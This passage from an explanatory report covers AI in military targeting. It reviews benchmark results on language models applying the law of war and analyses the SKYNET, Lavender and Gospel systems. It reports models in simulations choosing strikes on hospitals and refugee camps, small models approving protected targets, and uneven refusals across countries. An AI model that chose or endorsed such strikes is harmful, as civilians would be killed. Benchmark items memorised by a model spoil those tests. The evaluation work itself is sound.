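Researchers have started to test how language models handle attacks, although there is no set of correct answers to score them against. Drinkall tested three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in 90 simulated crises. In each, a single model played six fictional countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Every country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. The scenario was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and everything else stayed the same.

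Five of the strikes were on plainly civilian targets, such as a refugee camp or a hospital. Five more were on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge or a power station. As Drinkall points out, the law has no dual-use category; such a place either is or is not a military objective at the time. A strike on the refugee camp therefore counted as crossing a red line, and a strike on the bridge as a grey area that would need a closer look.

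| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Each simulation contained 252 choices, with six countries each making three choices per turn for 14 turns, so even LLaMA 3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. That is still alarming, because the targets were openly labelled as a refugee camp or a hospital. The models did not have to work out what the target was, which is usually the difficult part of distinction. But Drinkall acknowledges that having so many strikes on the menu may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players for comparison.

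Two further measures cover the severity of the harm. Drinkall assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on the average of three historical incidents: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. One measure is the average of these values over all such strikes, and the other is the highest value in each simulation. Average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after one or two turns would have missed some of the harm.

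Extra strikes can lower the average expected deaths per strike even as they raise the total. A model that bombs one hospital scores 210. If it also bombs ten bridges, the expected deaths rise to 260, but the average falls to about 24. The measure also leaves out what each strike would achieve and assigns no casualty value to strikes on military targets. It can rank models by the types of target they tend to choose, but it can't show whether any strike was proportionate, and Drinkall presents it only as a relative indicator.

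### Reciting the law and applying it

Models do much better when the question is about the rule itself. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%. In one sample question, an attack with a "significant" military advantage will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. This option restates the rule, so a model can choose it without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. The question has an undisputed answer only because it does not ask for that judgement.

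Models are also good at refusing openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of them, and GPT-4o was among those that refused over 98%. The same model hit a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. Part of the difference arises because a simulation offers 252 opportunities for a violation and a prompt offers only one. The tasks also differ, because a user who asks for help bombing a hospital makes the illegality obvious, while in a simulation the hospital is one of many options for a model that is trying to win.

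The broadest recent test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses newer models and messier situations. Nine models each drafted a plan of action for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Some scenarios included human shields or military targets next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Newer models have since replaced the leading three, so their scores are better read as a record of early 2026 than as a limit on what models can do.

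Some of the results are hard to dispute because they concern plain prohibitions. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing a model to run faster made this much worse, with the compliance of Llama 3.2 3B falling from 31.0% to 7.5%. If a military tested the full version and then deployed a compressed one, its test results would not apply to the model in use. Letting models reason in writing before they answered helped a little, by 3.8 percentage points on average.

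The scores for proportionality are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues asked three experts in military law to turn each legal principle into a checklist, and three language models then used the checklists to grade the plans. For proportionality, the experts relied on earlier cases to specify how to compare harm with advantage. This makes the grading consistent, but three other experts might well have written a different checklist, given how much the academics and officers in the survey disagreed. The proportionality checklist therefore deserves the least confidence, yet it covers the largest category of violation, disproportionate force, which made up 38% of the total.

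Li and colleagues checked the grading against human experts on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, five models matched the experts' verdicts 88.9% of the time on average. Without them, the models matched 71.1% of the time and wrongly reported violations in 20.0% of the compliant plans, compared with 6.2% with the checklists. The checklists clearly help, but experts wrote them, so they would be expected to bring the models closer to expert verdicts. The sample is small, and all three graders were also among the nine models under test, so a lead of a few points at the top of the ranking may not mean much.

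### Changing only the names

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the correct answers. If two descriptions of an attack differ only in a detail that should not matter, and the model labels one lawful and the other unlawful, one of those labels must be wrong, even if nobody can agree which.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested whether language models judge the same attack differently when the two countries swap roles. They wrote 61 scenarios involving war crimes, aggression and other violations, cast pairs such as Russia and Ukraine as attacker and victim, then reversed them. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, classified the attacks, rated their severity and argued each side's case. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two responses in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored their differences from 0 to 3 on five aspects, including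 the wording, the legal standards and who received the blame, for a maximum of 15.

All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or uncontroversial pairs such as France and Germany. Their average scores for the tense pairs ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, and each model scored 0.50 to 2.11 points higher on these than on the other pairs. Some of the difference came from models that refused to answer, or called the scenario false, for only one of the two countries. Hiding the countries' names from the grader changed the scores only slightly, so the grader's bias is unlikely to explain the result.

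Swapping the countries' names can matter legally, since a treaty may bind one country and not the other, and this could justify a few of the differences. But the responses also differed substantially when Abboud and colleagues kept the countries in place and reworded only the opening sentence, which treaties cannot justify. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points to the difference. The models ran with their written reasoning switched off or set to low, so they might be more consistent if they reasoned for longer.

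Refusals in Li and colleagues' scenarios were also uneven. All three closed models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. The team had removed the countries' names, but the models may have recognised some of the wars anyway.

Consistency is necessary for a reliable legal judgement, but a model can be consistent and wrong. If a model accepted 300 civilian deaths in an attack on the headquarters under every wording and for every pair of countries, it would have a perfect score of zero, even though at least half of the officers who gave De Wijze and colleagues a number would have accepted no more than 50.

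## SKYNET: finding couriers in phone records

The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan partly by tracking an al-Qaeda courier through patterns in phone calls. Jones (2011) observed in *Al-Qaeda's Persistent Sanctuary* that the deaths of senior leaders were making the group rely more on couriers. In June 2012, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, presented SKYNET, a system for finding more couriers. It scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled the phone use of a few known couriers.

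The NSA presentation *SKYNET* (2012) describes a learned model and gives its error rates, which is rare for an intelligence system. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and the American news site The Intercept (2015) published them.

### Seven known phones

SKYNET used metadata, which records the numbers a phone contacts, when it contacts them and which mobile masts it uses, but not what anyone says. The analysts turned each phone's records into 80 features, such as its average number of incoming calls a day. A second leaked presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists other signs they looked for, including frequent changes of SIM card, phones that only received calls and overnight trips. Parts of the system needed no machine learning. For example, a database search can find everyone who travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month.

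The analysts had seven examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. They first averaged the features of these pairs and scored other phones by their distance from the average. This worked badly, because a threshold that found half of the known couriers also flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across the country.

They did far better with a random forest, a form of supervised learning that combines many decision trees. The standard recipe has five steps:

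1. Draw a random sample of the labelled phones.
2. Pick a few features at random, and find the yes-or-no question about one of them that best separates the couriers in the sample from everyone else, such as "did this phone use more than 40 masts in a week?"
3. Split the sample by the answer, and repeat step 2 within each part until the parts contain mostly one kind of phone. The result is one tree.
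4. Grow several hundred trees from fresh samples.
5. Run a new phone through every tree. Its score is the share of trees that class it as a courier's.

Averaging over many trees reduces the errors peculiar to any single tree, but it can't make up for having so few couriers. Suppose a model trains on six courier phones, and none of the 80 features has anything to do with being a courier. On any one feature, all six will fall in the same half of the population with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. If the features are independent, two or three of the 80 will therefore seem to distinguish couriers by chance.

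### Everyone else as a negative

The model also needed examples of people who were not couriers, but nobody had a verified list of such people. So the analysts drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. Statisticians call this method "learning from positive and unlabelled data".

Assuming that randomly sampled phone users are not couriers produces few wrong labels if couriers are rare. If couriers used 100 of the 55 million phones, a random sample of 100,000 would include 0.18 of their phones on average. But most people in a random sample live very differently from couriers, so a random forest can separate the two groups well just by picking out people who travel a lot and make few calls. The sample contains few lorry drivers, cloth merchants or reporters, so training does little to make the forest distinguish them from couriers.

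The NSA analysts found that performance depended heavily on which phones they used as negatives. In early tests of the averaging method, the miss rate and the false alarm rate were equal at 10 to 20%. Performance was "much worse" when they used only phones that had been seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and excluded those of the US and its closest intelligence partners.

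The few positives may also be unrepresentative of couriers in general. A model trained this way estimates the chance that a phone is on the list of known couriers, which is lower than the chance that it belongs to a courier. If the list were a random 7% of all couriers' phones, the first probability would be 7% of the second for every phone, and the ranking would still be right. But the seven pairs belonged to couriers the US had identified. More careful couriers may have used their phones quite differently, and the model would then tend to rank them low.

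### The base-rate arithmetic

With the threshold set to miss half of the known couriers, the random forest flagged 0.18% of the random phones. After the analysts added more positive examples, the rate fell to 0.008%, or one phone in 12,500. Across 55 million phones, these rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false positives, respectively.

The next step is to estimate the number of real couriers. Jones put al-Qaeda's membership in Pakistan in 2011 at "perhaps less than 300", though affiliated groups had more. A year earlier the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center had estimated somewhat more than 300 leaders and fighters in the tribal region, according to *Intel Officials Estimate Al Qaeda Numbers Fewer Than 500 Operatives* (2010). Most members presumably did other work, so 100 couriers with one phone each seems a generous guess. The base rate, or share of all the phones that belong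 to couriers, is then 100 in 55 million, about 0.0000018.

Precision is the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers. Bayes' rule gives it from the base rate and the two error rates:

P(courier | flagged) = P(flagged | courier) × P(courier) / [P(flagged | courier) × P(courier) + P(flagged | not courier) × P(not courier)]

With the lower false-positive rate, this is

(0.5 × 0.0000018) / (0.5 × 0.0000018 + 0.00008 × 0.9999982) ≈ 0.011

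If there were 100 couriers, the model would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other people, so about 1% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. This percentage depends on the guess of 100, so the table repeats the calculation for larger numbers.

| Couriers' phones in the population | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 150 | 0.15% | 3.3% |
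| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

The second row treats every al-Qaeda member in Pakistan as a courier. The third allows for members with several phones each, or for couriers who worked for allied groups. There would have to be about 8,800 courier phones for even half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers. Some of the other 4,400 flagged phones might have belonged to other kinds of militants, but the analysts did not measure how well the model found those.

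A false-positive rate well below 1% is misleading here because it is a share of about 55 million innocent people, so even a small rate means many false alarms. It would also be hard to show that a stricter threshold had solved the problem. If the model found 50 couriers, it could wrongly flag only five or six phones in the whole country, or about one in ten million, for nine in ten flagged phones to belong to couriers. A test on 100,000 random phones cannot reliably distinguish that rate from one a hundred times higher.

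### Testing on near neighbours

Even the 0.008% may be too favourable. *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, published by Just Security, recounts the data scientist Patrick Ball's attack on the NSA's use of machine learning. A common complaint about SKYNET is that the NSA tested the model on examples too similar to those it had learned from. The crudest version of this complaint, that the agency used the same records for both, seems to be wrong, because the analysts held out each of the seven pairs in turn, trained the model on the rest and then scored the held-out pair.

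It is unclear whether the seven pairs belonged to seven different men. Swapping SIM cards was one of the habits SKYNET looked for, and a man with two SIM cards could supply two of the pairs. If one was held out, the model would already have been trained on his records from the other. Even if there were seven men, all of them served al-Qaeda's senior leadership. When the analysts grouped phones by their 80 features, those linked to the leadership mostly ended up together, so a held-out courier was easier to find than one from a different group would have been.

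The drop from 0.18% to 0.008% deserves the most suspicion. To get more positive examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number could appear in such a report because its owner was merely related to a courier. Choosing phones by their travel and then training on travel features also makes couriers look more alike than they are. If any of the added phones were also used as test cases, the improvement partly reflects the analysts' own selection. Another measure, the average of one divided by the held-out phone's rank, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

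The samples are also tiny. In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.008% is eight phones. Finding about half of seven couriers is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from below 20% to above 80%.

The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones in the country were already under NSA surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. That is about 33 times as many, so the model had probably found a real pattern, unless some of the 21 were phones it had trained on. But being under surveillance was a loose proxy for being a courier. If the chance figure refers to the same 55 million phones, the NSA was already monitoring about 70,000 of them, far more than there can have been couriers. In the visible part of the list, The Intercept found members of Pakistan's own spy agency and one entry identified only as "Sikh Extremist".

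### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts gave the example of Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He was probably the owner of the phone with the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. On their slide about him, the analysts listed a terrorist watch-list number and described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera.

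Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. Letters from bin Laden's house suggest that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist it was comfortable dealing with. In one letter, bin Laden worried that someone might hide a tracking chip in the belongings of visiting journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan".

A reporter who covers militants has to visit the towns where they live and speak to people they trust. His phone may therefore have resembled a courier's on many of the features, in which case the forest was working as trained. The claim that he was a member of al-Qaeda probably did not come from the forest. The Intercept points out that his watch-list number suggests the government already had a file on him. His case is therefore poor evidence of the model's accuracy, since the analysts were comparing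 its output with a database that may have been wrong about him for similar reasons. The NSA declined to explain the listing.

Zaidan was harmed even without a strike. After the reports, Al Jazeera moved him from Islamabad to its headquarters in Qatar, according to Courthouse News.

### From surveillance to strikes

No public evidence ties a SKYNET score directly to a strike, so the 4,400 false positives can't be taken as a count of people killed by an algorithm. Martin Robbins of *The Guardian* questioned whether and how the agency's output had informed targeting, and Just Security considers it much more likely that such tools were one source of intelligence among several. The second presentation describes a "human in the loop" who reviewed travel reports, checked who else had been at a meeting place and set priorities, which looks like a procedure for deciding whom to watch next.

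However, Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The Intercept reported that other leaked documents show metadata and phone tracking often helped to identify drone targets. This is good evidence that phone records contributed to strikes, but not that this model's scores did.

Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five airstrikes in Syria, sued the US government because they believed they were on its "Kill List" of people approved for killing or capture. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim in 2018. *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that the judge did so because appearing in an intelligence database does not imply being on the Kill List. *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF* (Chesney, 2018) notes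 that the terrorist watch list is vastly larger than the Kill List. The judge found Zaidan's fear speculative but did not find that he was safe. An appeals court dismissed Kareem's suit in 2021 (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*), so the case never established what the scores were for.

For surveillance, a precision of 1% can be very useful. The analysts would have 4,450 phones to examine instead of 55 million, and each flagged phone would be about 6,000 times as likely to belong to a courier as one picked at random. This would invade the privacy of 4,400 innocent people, which is a serious harm, but the analysts could still correct a mistake.

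If the same list selected people to kill, about 99% of them would not be couriers. Some of the remaining 50 might not be lawful targets either, because the model learned only the label "courier". Just Security stresses that membership of a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. The Defense Department's manual at the time rejected a legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, but a 1% chance of being a courier is hard to describe as mere doubt.

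Further evidence can make up for a weak score only if it is strong and independent of the score. A flagged phone starts with odds of 50 to 4,400, or 1 to 88, of belonging to a courier. Suppose an informant is 100 times as likely to report a courier as an innocent person. The informant's report would raise the odds to 100 to 88, a probability of 53%. A second check based on the same travel records would add almost nothing, although a commander would see two sources that agree.

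Just Security finds no inherent legal difference between a score of this kind and a tip from an informant, since both can be wrong and both matter according to the weight people give them. If officials accepted the score uncritically, the system would differ little from an autonomous weapon, even with their approval. A strike also ends the surveillance that might have exposed an error in the score. US records listed the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown", and such records cannot be used to correct a wrong label.

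## Lavender: scoring people in Gaza as militants

Nobody has publicly tied a SKYNET score to a strike, but officers say they bombed men because of their scores from Lavender, an Israeli system that scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers in *‘Lavender’*, for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *The Guardian*'s story on the same testimony is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said.

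### The officers' account

Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned from data on known members, then searched surveillance records for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". The book lists suspicious features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

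The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each man's identity and role. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender, which at its peak marked 37,000 people.

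About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. From then on, officers could adopt its list without looking at the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man, because the army believed that the armed wings had no women. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Two officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

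B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a phone's owner had given it to his brother or son. Listening to the user's voice can't reveal this, though it can reveal that a phone now belongs to a woman.

The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said that it lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that everyone on the list became a target some weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. The figure of 37,000 counts the people marked, and the number of strikes that resulted from their scores is unknown.

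### The army's account

IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the IDF's denial that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. It denies that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. The IDF says its procedures require an analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it before a commander decides whether to strike.

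There is good evidence that the army had a learned model of some kind. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines*, the same official disclosed that the army had used an AI system in 2021 to identify leaders of Hamas missile units. Human Rights Watch (2024) identifies the method in the lecture as learning from positive and unlabelled data, which SKYNET also used. It believes the tool was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology.

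The denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture, unless the army counts only an analyst's final decision as "identifying" someone. It is less certain that the model in the lecture was Lavender. A database can also store scores that another program calculated, so both descriptions could be partly right.

The dispute over human review mostly reflects a difference between what the IDF says its procedures require and what the officers say they did in the first weeks of the war. People under pressure do not always follow procedures. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

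Interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak nevertheless argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Both conclusions depend heavily on the officers' testimony about how the army used the scores.

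### Who counts as a "Hamas operative"

An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Another officer asked whether the term covered someone who helps Hamas without being paid, or someone who has left the group.

The legal categories are narrower, and lawyers disagree about one of them. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) takes the view, shared by many states, that an attacker may target any member of an organised armed group except medical and religious staff. The IDF's procedures similarly refer to members of a group such as Hamas's military wing. The ICRC requires the person to have a continuous combat function. The table shows how each view treats people who are not taking a direct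 part in hostilities at the time.

| Person | Any member is a target | ICRC's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter in the military wing | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Full-time clerk in the military wing | Lawful target | Protected |
| Civil defence worker paid by the Hamas government | Protected | Protected |
| Former fighter who has left the group | Protected | Protected |
| Unpaid civilian helper | Protected | Protected |

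A loose label could cover all five. The mistake would also affect people outside the training data. For example, civil defence crews may call each other late at night and hurry to places that have just been bombed. If their records are labelled "operative", the model learns to give this pattern a high score, and may then mark ambulance drivers and repair crews who have never worked for Hamas. The officer from the training team also said that these records made Lavender more likely to select civilians.

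Human Rights Watch adds that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". Nobody has shown that such definitions entered Lavender's training data. If they did, the label would record a government's view of an organisation rather than a status under the law of war, which has no "terrorist" category.

The war may also have changed what the features indicated. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave. Moving house often might have distinguished some militants in peacetime, but now much of the population was moving. One officer said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. If the model used these features and its developers had not retrained it, fleeing could have raised ordinary people's scores.

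### What the 90% measured

The staff checked only people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90% is Lavender's precision and does not show how many militants it missed. The figure isn't implausible, since militants were a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers were of Pakistan's. If it is right, 10% of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, were there by mistake.

A small sample adds some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270, the 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 93%, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes.

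A larger problem is that the staff were comparing Lavender's judgements with their own. If Lavender marks a man as a militant because his phone often contacts a known cell, an analyst who checks the same phone records may agree. If the man's brother was using the phone, both are wrong, but the case counts as correct. Analysts can also wrongly reject a real militant, so the true precision could be above 90%.

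They may also have been answering too broad a question. Abraham describes the result as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, while B. treated the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. A civil defence worker may be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to the military wing. The next table shows how the total number of civilians changes if some of the 33,300 "correct" people were civilians, assuming the other 3,700 were all civilians. The shares in the first column are invented.

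| Civilians among the "correct" 90% | Civilians on the whole list |
|---|---|
| None | 3,700 (10%) |
| 5% | 5,365 (14.5%) |
| 10% | 7,030 (19%) |
| 20% | 10,360 (28%) |

A second check by analysts using the same loose definition would not reveal these additional civilians. The 90% also applies only to the threshold used at the time of the check. B. said the army later used lower thresholds, which brought in police officers and civil defence staff. RUSI found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

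### The threshold as a value choice

Decision theory makes explicit the value choice behind a threshold. Let p be the probability that a man is a lawful target, C_FP the cost of attacking him if he is not (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of sparing him if he is (a false negative). Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

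p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If an officer thinks that killing a civilian by mistake is 19 times as bad as sparing a junior militant, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. For a man with p = 0.90, attacking has an expected loss of 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.90, so the officer should hold fire. An officer who puts the ratio at 4 gets a threshold of 0.80 and should attack the same man on the same evidence.

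The rule can also be used to work out the ratio from the threshold. A threshold of 0.90 implies a ratio of 9, and lowering it to 0.80 reduces the implied ratio to 4. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were demanding more. A shortage of targets does not make a civilian's death less bad or a spared militant more dangerous, so under the rule, it is no reason to lower the threshold.

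The calculation so far leaves out bystanders, such as the man's family. If a strike will also do harm B by killing bystanders, whether or not the man is a militant, attacking does less expected harm than sparing him only when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP + B. If each civilian death counts as 1, p is 0.90 and 15 bystanders are expected to die, C_FN must be more than 15.1/0.90, or about 16.8. An officer who accepts this strike is therefore treating the sparing of one junior militant as worse than the deaths of 16 civilians. By the same valuation, the officer should attack a man who is alone at home whenever p exceeds 1/17.8, or about 6%.

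Few commanders would defend that. The reported limits were maximums, and many strikes may have involved fewer expected deaths. Arguably, targeting a civilian by mistake is also worse than killing one incidentally, which would raise the 6%. Even so, it's hard to see how one consistent set of values could produce both a limit of 15 and a high score threshold.

The rule also fails if the score is not a true probability. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, which treats attacking a civilian as nine times as bad as sparing a militant, and the model scores 1,000 men at 0.91. If only 70% of them are militants, attacking them all means attacking 300 civilians, which counts as 2,700 units of harm. Sparing them all means sparing 700 militants, which counts as 700 units. Following the rule would still mean attacking them all, although that is nearly four times as harmful.

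Nothing public shows that anyone calibrated Lavender's scores. Ranking people, as in the Tel Aviv lecture, establishes only who scores higher than whom. An average accuracy of 90% for the whole list doesn't establish how likely each person on it is to be a militant. If 20,000 people on the list each had a 97% probability of being militants and the other 17,000 each had an 82% probability, the average would still be about 90%. An officer who required at least 90% for each person should not attack anyone in the second group.

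### How certain an attacker must be

The law does not set a value for p. Schmitt and Schauss explain that the drafters of Article 50 never settled how much doubt triggers its presumption of civilian status. In practice, states attack despite some doubt. Britain's military manual applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt" and says the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty", while a 2013 US policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

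Schmitt and Schauss propose that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They express this as

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the effect that the attacker wants, such as disrupting enemy communications, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH and P_UH are the corresponding terms for unintended harm if the attacker has misidentified the target. P_DE is the product of three factors: the probability of correct identification, the probability that the strike kills the target, and the strength of the link (N) between that death and the wanted effect. P_UH is the probability of misidentification times the probability that the strike kills. For a person, the probability of being killed is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. Writing p for the probability of correct identification leaves

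p > V_UH / (V_UH + N × V_DE)

This is the earlier threshold with V_UH in place of C_FP and N × V_DE in place of C_FN. If V_UH and N × V_DE are both 10 for an important commander, the required certainty is 50%. For a junior fighter whose death would barely affect operations, N × V_DE might be 1, and the required certainty rises to 91%.

The practice the officers describe may use analysts' time efficiently, but it applies the weakest check to junior militants, for whom Schmitt and Schauss's approach demands the most certainty. One officer defended checking the intelligence carefully only for senior commanders and accepting the "margin of error" for junior militants, because time and staff were short.

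Their approach is fairly permissive about attacking valuable targets. If N × V_DE were nine times V_UH, it would allow an attack on a man who had only slightly more than a 10% chance of being the commander. Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work they discuss, would rule this out. He requires the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and he raises the standard steeply for less valuable targets. His reason is that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. Haque's minimum fits the presumption of civilian status better, since there is clearly doubt about a man who is probably a civilian.

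Another scholar, Geoffrey Corn, borrows graded standards of proof from US constitutional law. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack regular military personnel and equipment, but attacking a civilian thought to be taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of evidence. A score could meet either standard only if somebody knew how reliable it was. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula mechanically, because nobody can precisely measure the value of an attack's effect.

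The ICRC's guidance bases the standard of certainty on what an attacker could reasonably achieve, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. A man at home with his family at night is rarely an urgent threat, so more checking would often have been possible. The length of the list made this difficult. One person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could review them all in about 206 hours, but at two hours per name, a hundred analysts working twelve-hour days would need about two months. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) suggests that the tools could have been useful if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate every recommendation. The army could also have shortened the list by raising the score threshold.

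### The Gospel and the missing negatives

A related system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other objects as targets. The IDF acknowledges that the system suggests objects that are more likely to have links to armed groups, and says analysts must then investigate them. A *Washington Post* report in the NZ Herald describes the Gospel as machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. Its image recognition can find tiny changes in years of satellite pictures that might indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel.

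*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports estimates from Tal Mimran, who worked for the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations. He said that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and associated systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days.

JINSA, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, credits the army's AI with making strikes faster and more precise in the May 2021 conflict in Gaza (JINSA, 2021). But it also reports that the army lacked data for training its algorithms on what was not a target, because nobody had kept records of the possible targets that analysts examined and rejected.

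Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious sites, accept 600 and reject 400. The rejected sites might include a farmer's new well, a trench for a sewage pipe and a metal workshop. They are the most useful negative examples because they look like targets. Without them, developers have to contrast the 600 accepted sites with ordinary buildings, and a model can separate those two groups accurately just by detecting fresh digging. It may then score the farmer's well as highly as a tunnel shaft.

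The NSA had no verified negative examples when it trained SKYNET, but Israeli analysts had made judgements that could have been used as negative examples. Losing those judgements also makes testing harder, because developers cannot measure how often the model flags a site that an analyst would reject.

JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms became better at finding targets as they processed more data. If the army adds accepted suggestions to the training data but discards rejected ones, the cycle can also amplify mistakes. For example, if an analyst accepts a suggestion that mislabels a well as a tunnel shaft, the model may suggest more wells.

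JINSA's vice president for policy, Blaise Misztal, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the army had fixed the problem. The IDF does not mention rejected targets in its 2026 update. Keeping records of them would not settle what should count as a target. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch cites, the Gospel's categories included "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The law of war has no such category. If analysts accepted these buildings as targets, a complete archive of rejected sites would only help the model find more buildings like them.

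## Project Maven: recognising people and vehicles in new places

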